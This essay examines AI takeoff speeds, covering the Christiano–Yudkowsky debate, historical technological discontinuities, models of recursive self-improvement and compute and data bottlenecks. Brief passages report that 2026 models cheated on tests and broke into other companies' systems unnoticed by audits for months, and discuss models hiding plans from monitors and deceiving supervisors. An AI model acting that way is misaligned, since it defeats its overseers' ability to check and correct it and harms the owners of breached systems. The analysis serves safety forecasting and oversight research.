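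Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification, makes the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also affect the world almost as much, so weaker systems should transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive.

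The argument depends on competition. When many developers are trying to build the same thing, one of them will sell a partial version as soon as it is useful. A leap would require a design that is nearly worthless until it is finished, or one that nobody else is looking for.

Christiano's prediction is about the whole economy. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one. People call this a "slow takeoff", although it would be faster than any growth in history. Even if every step were small, a supervisor could have too little time to check each one.

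The steps between record holders since 2023 fit this view quite well. Even o1, the clearest leap, led the index for only just over three months, and roughly a month after it went on sale, DeepSeek released a model that scored about 3 points lower. But competition smooths the industry's progress more than it smooths any one company's.

### Why a smooth curve might not help

In a November 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that we can learn little from a smooth total about the events underneath it. British economic output, which supporters of continuity cite as evidence, rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, but nobody could have worked out from that curve what a steam engine would do. Similarly, a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, but we can't tell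 from the error alone which abilities the model has gained.

Yudkowsky also uses human evolution as an example. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so they are a poor example of a slightly worse engineer. AI developers, in contrast, select for useful abilities at every stage.

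This is a good reply for programming or mathematics, where companies compete and measure their progress. It is weaker for abilities that no developer is aiming at, such as recognising a test or hiding a plan from a monitor. Companies aren't competing to sell slightly weaker versions of these abilities, which could become much stronger before anyone thinks to measure them.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, describes a related danger, the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to work in many new fields at about the same time but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't carry over. The analogy is again to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. Human intelligence now works far outside the environment of our ancestors, and people have used it to invent contraception.

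Soares's claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't require a large step on any index. A model two points stronger than its predecessor could be the first to turn against people. The best reply is that developers can keep testing and retraining models as abilities spread, and would probably see milder failures first. The misconduct of 2026 gives this some support, since models cheated on tests and broke into other companies' systems before they were capable of anything much worse. But Anthropic's audits missed that behaviour for months, and testing models that people can still contain can't show how a much more capable one would behave.

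### What a discontinuity looked like in other technologies

AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it is worth at least 100. A discontinuity is robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports results for 37 technological trends, in which it found ten large robust discontinuities and five moderate ones. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear to confirm that the events were discontinuities. The table compares some examples from AI Impacts (2015) with the largest recent step in AI.

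| Advance | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| R-7 ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Argon flash | Brightness of artificial light | about 1,000 |
| o1, 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 1 to 1.6 years early |

By this definition, o1 falls far short of even a moderate discontinuity. At the earlier rate of 6 index points a year, a model would have to gain more than 60 points at once to qualify, and only about 54 points separate the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from GPT-6 Astra.

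That makes the definition too strict for judging whether a step is safe. AI Impacts built it for technologies that often changed only modestly in ten years. Someone checking a new model has weeks or months to do it, and o1's lead over the trend equals six to ten of the 60-day intervals at which OpenAI and Anthropic now release models.

The choice of measure also matters. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the GPT models had earlier gained 5 percentage points in four years. At that pace, the rise from o1-preview to the announced o3 would have taken 46 years, which is enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. But a percentage score can't rise in a straight line for long, so this case belongs with the 48 unclear ones.

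The study's results should not be used as odds for AI, because AI Impacts looked for potentially discontinuous cases rather than sampling trends at random, and many of the trends run for centuries. More usefully, the study found that discontinuities often came with sharp changes in the rate of growth. Reasoning models followed the same pattern, with a modest jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. After an unusually large step, a forecaster should therefore consider that a new trend may have begun, instead of assuming a return to the old one.

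### How help from AI could enlarge the steps

AI can speed up AI research gradually and still make later steps much larger. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which early systems help a little, later ones help more, and near-human ones do most of the research. Each stage takes less time than the one before, without any sudden breakthrough.

Suppose a company with a fixed number of staff and chips starts out gaining 14 index points a year and releases a model every 60 days. Each point it gains makes the next one 15% harder to find, but also makes its AI more useful, which increases the company's effective research effort.

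| Gain in research effort per point | Pace after 10 points | Pace after 20 points | Step per release by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8 a year | 5 a year | 0.8 points |
| 15% | 14 a year | 14 a year | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 21 a year | 33 a year | 5.4 points |

In the first row, research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up, so progress slows. In the last row, AI's help outpaces the growing difficulty, and each release brings a larger step than the one before. The two cases differ by only a few percentage points and would be hard to tell apart from the first few data points. Real companies also keep adding staff and chips, so even the first row doesn't imply that progress will slow down in practice.

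### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The figures of 15% and 9% come from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it going without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

r × x × k > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, meaning the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. The variable *x* is the gain in research effort per index point, and *k* is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

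Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate *k* at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The condition then holds if *x* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Opus 4.8 is about one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

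To estimate the actual value of *x*, they start from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. If AI gave engineers no help in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and capability has risen 16 points since, each point raised productivity by about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual value of *x* is probably lower.

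They also expect *x* to rise as models improve, and staff surveys provide weak evidence that it has. Staff reported a twofold gain with Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. The two models are about 6 points apart on Epoch's scale, so the increase works out at 12% per point. The evidence is weak because the two surveys reported different averages.

The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would lower the threshold. Results from Meta's Llama 3.1 models would raise it, because they gained 5 to 11 index points per tenfold increase in compute, while a *k* of 6.5 implies 15. The next table gives the threshold for *x* under each combination.

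| Return to research, *r* | 15 points per tenfold | 11 points per tenfold | 5 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 21% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 17% | 38% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 11% | 24% |

The 9% estimate is high enough in only one of the nine cases. This supports the conclusion that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but how far it was from the threshold is very unclear.

Chan and colleagues also think AI's contribution has not reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to be close. Their paper has unusual weight because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote it with people who work on frontier models, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They estimate that after AI had taken over all AI research, the pace of research would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else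 held research back.

At ten times the current 14 points a year, models would gain 23 points in 60 days, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Nothing in the release record comes near a gain that large in so short a time. The result also depends on full automation with no other bottleneck, which is a demanding condition.

METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power, so the speedup doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. A steady pace wouldn't show that the threshold is far away either, because in the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole industry self-amplifying when no single company is.

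### Limits on compute, data and experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so having more ideas is of little use to a company that can't test most of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, because researchers can often predict large-scale results from small tests.

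Better methods may also raise capability only when training runs are larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. But they add that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute kept growing, and if that growth stopped, researchers or their AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small runs.

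AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. Better models may find improvements that today's agents can't, so the plateau may not apply to them.

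The result could be a temporary increase in step size. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, the total would fall by at most half. Steps would grow for a while and then shrink, so anyone who extended the trend while steps were growing would badly overestimate the later ones.

Data limits are likely to affect some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning gets around this shortage in mathematics and programming, but in fields such as biology, progress may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. The largest steps would then come in work that is easy to check, which would help supervisors in those fields.

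Training runs can last three months or more, which might set a minimum time between steps. So far they haven't, because companies can improve one base model several times through post-training. More money may also ease the limit on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, although new chip factories and data centres take years to build.

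METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion. According to Zvi, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

### What eighteen steps can support

The index contains only 18 steps between record holders, counting the one to GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, generously, that they all come from one unchanging process. The largest step is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the series, so the chance that one of the next *m* steps beats all *n* earlier ones is

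m / (n + m)

Companies set eight records in the year to June 2026. If they set another eight, the chance that at least one would be a larger step than any since GPT-4 is 8/26, or about 31%. The formula doesn't estimate how much larger that step would be.

A small sample of past steps can easily suggest too low a ceiling for later ones. The largest step since o1 had been 3.2 points, but the next record, set by Astra, was about 4.5 points higher than the previous one.

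A forecast from the trend line would have done much better, since Astra's score was within about two points of the line. Progress over a year is easier to predict than a single step, because the size of a step also depends on when companies choose to release their models. This is the best argument for using the record to make predictions, but it only holds while the trend continues.

Extending the trend for non-reasoning models in June 2024 would have predicted a rise of about 3 points in the record score by December, but it rose by 12.7. The history of scores contains only one change on that scale, which is too few to estimate how often new methods cause such changes or how large they tend to be. A long enough history could include their average effect. OpenAI was better placed than outsiders to predict this rise, because the gains from reasoning training rose smoothly with the compute it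 used. A company may therefore be able to foresee a step from its own training runs that it could not predict from its past releases.

Forecasts can also be too high if progress slows. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow much faster than the total. OpenAI's average gain of about 16 index points a year between GPT-5 and Astra shows no slowdown yet.

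A more basic problem is that most of the steps took place while people could still check the models' work. The tests behind the index have known answers, and METR could time professionals on its tasks. If models move beyond what people can verify, measurement and supervision become less reliable together. Past steps also can't show how a model will behave once it can deceive its supervisors. Still, people are unlikely to lose the ability to check models' work all at once or entirely. When OpenAI noticed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, for example, it could still test the model in other ways.

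Better data would make feedback from AI easier to forecast. Both September papers recommend that companies disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much of the research AI contributes. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can rise within a given period. A developer could set itself such a limit without predicting the next step, by testing checkpoints during training and stopping when one reaches the limit.
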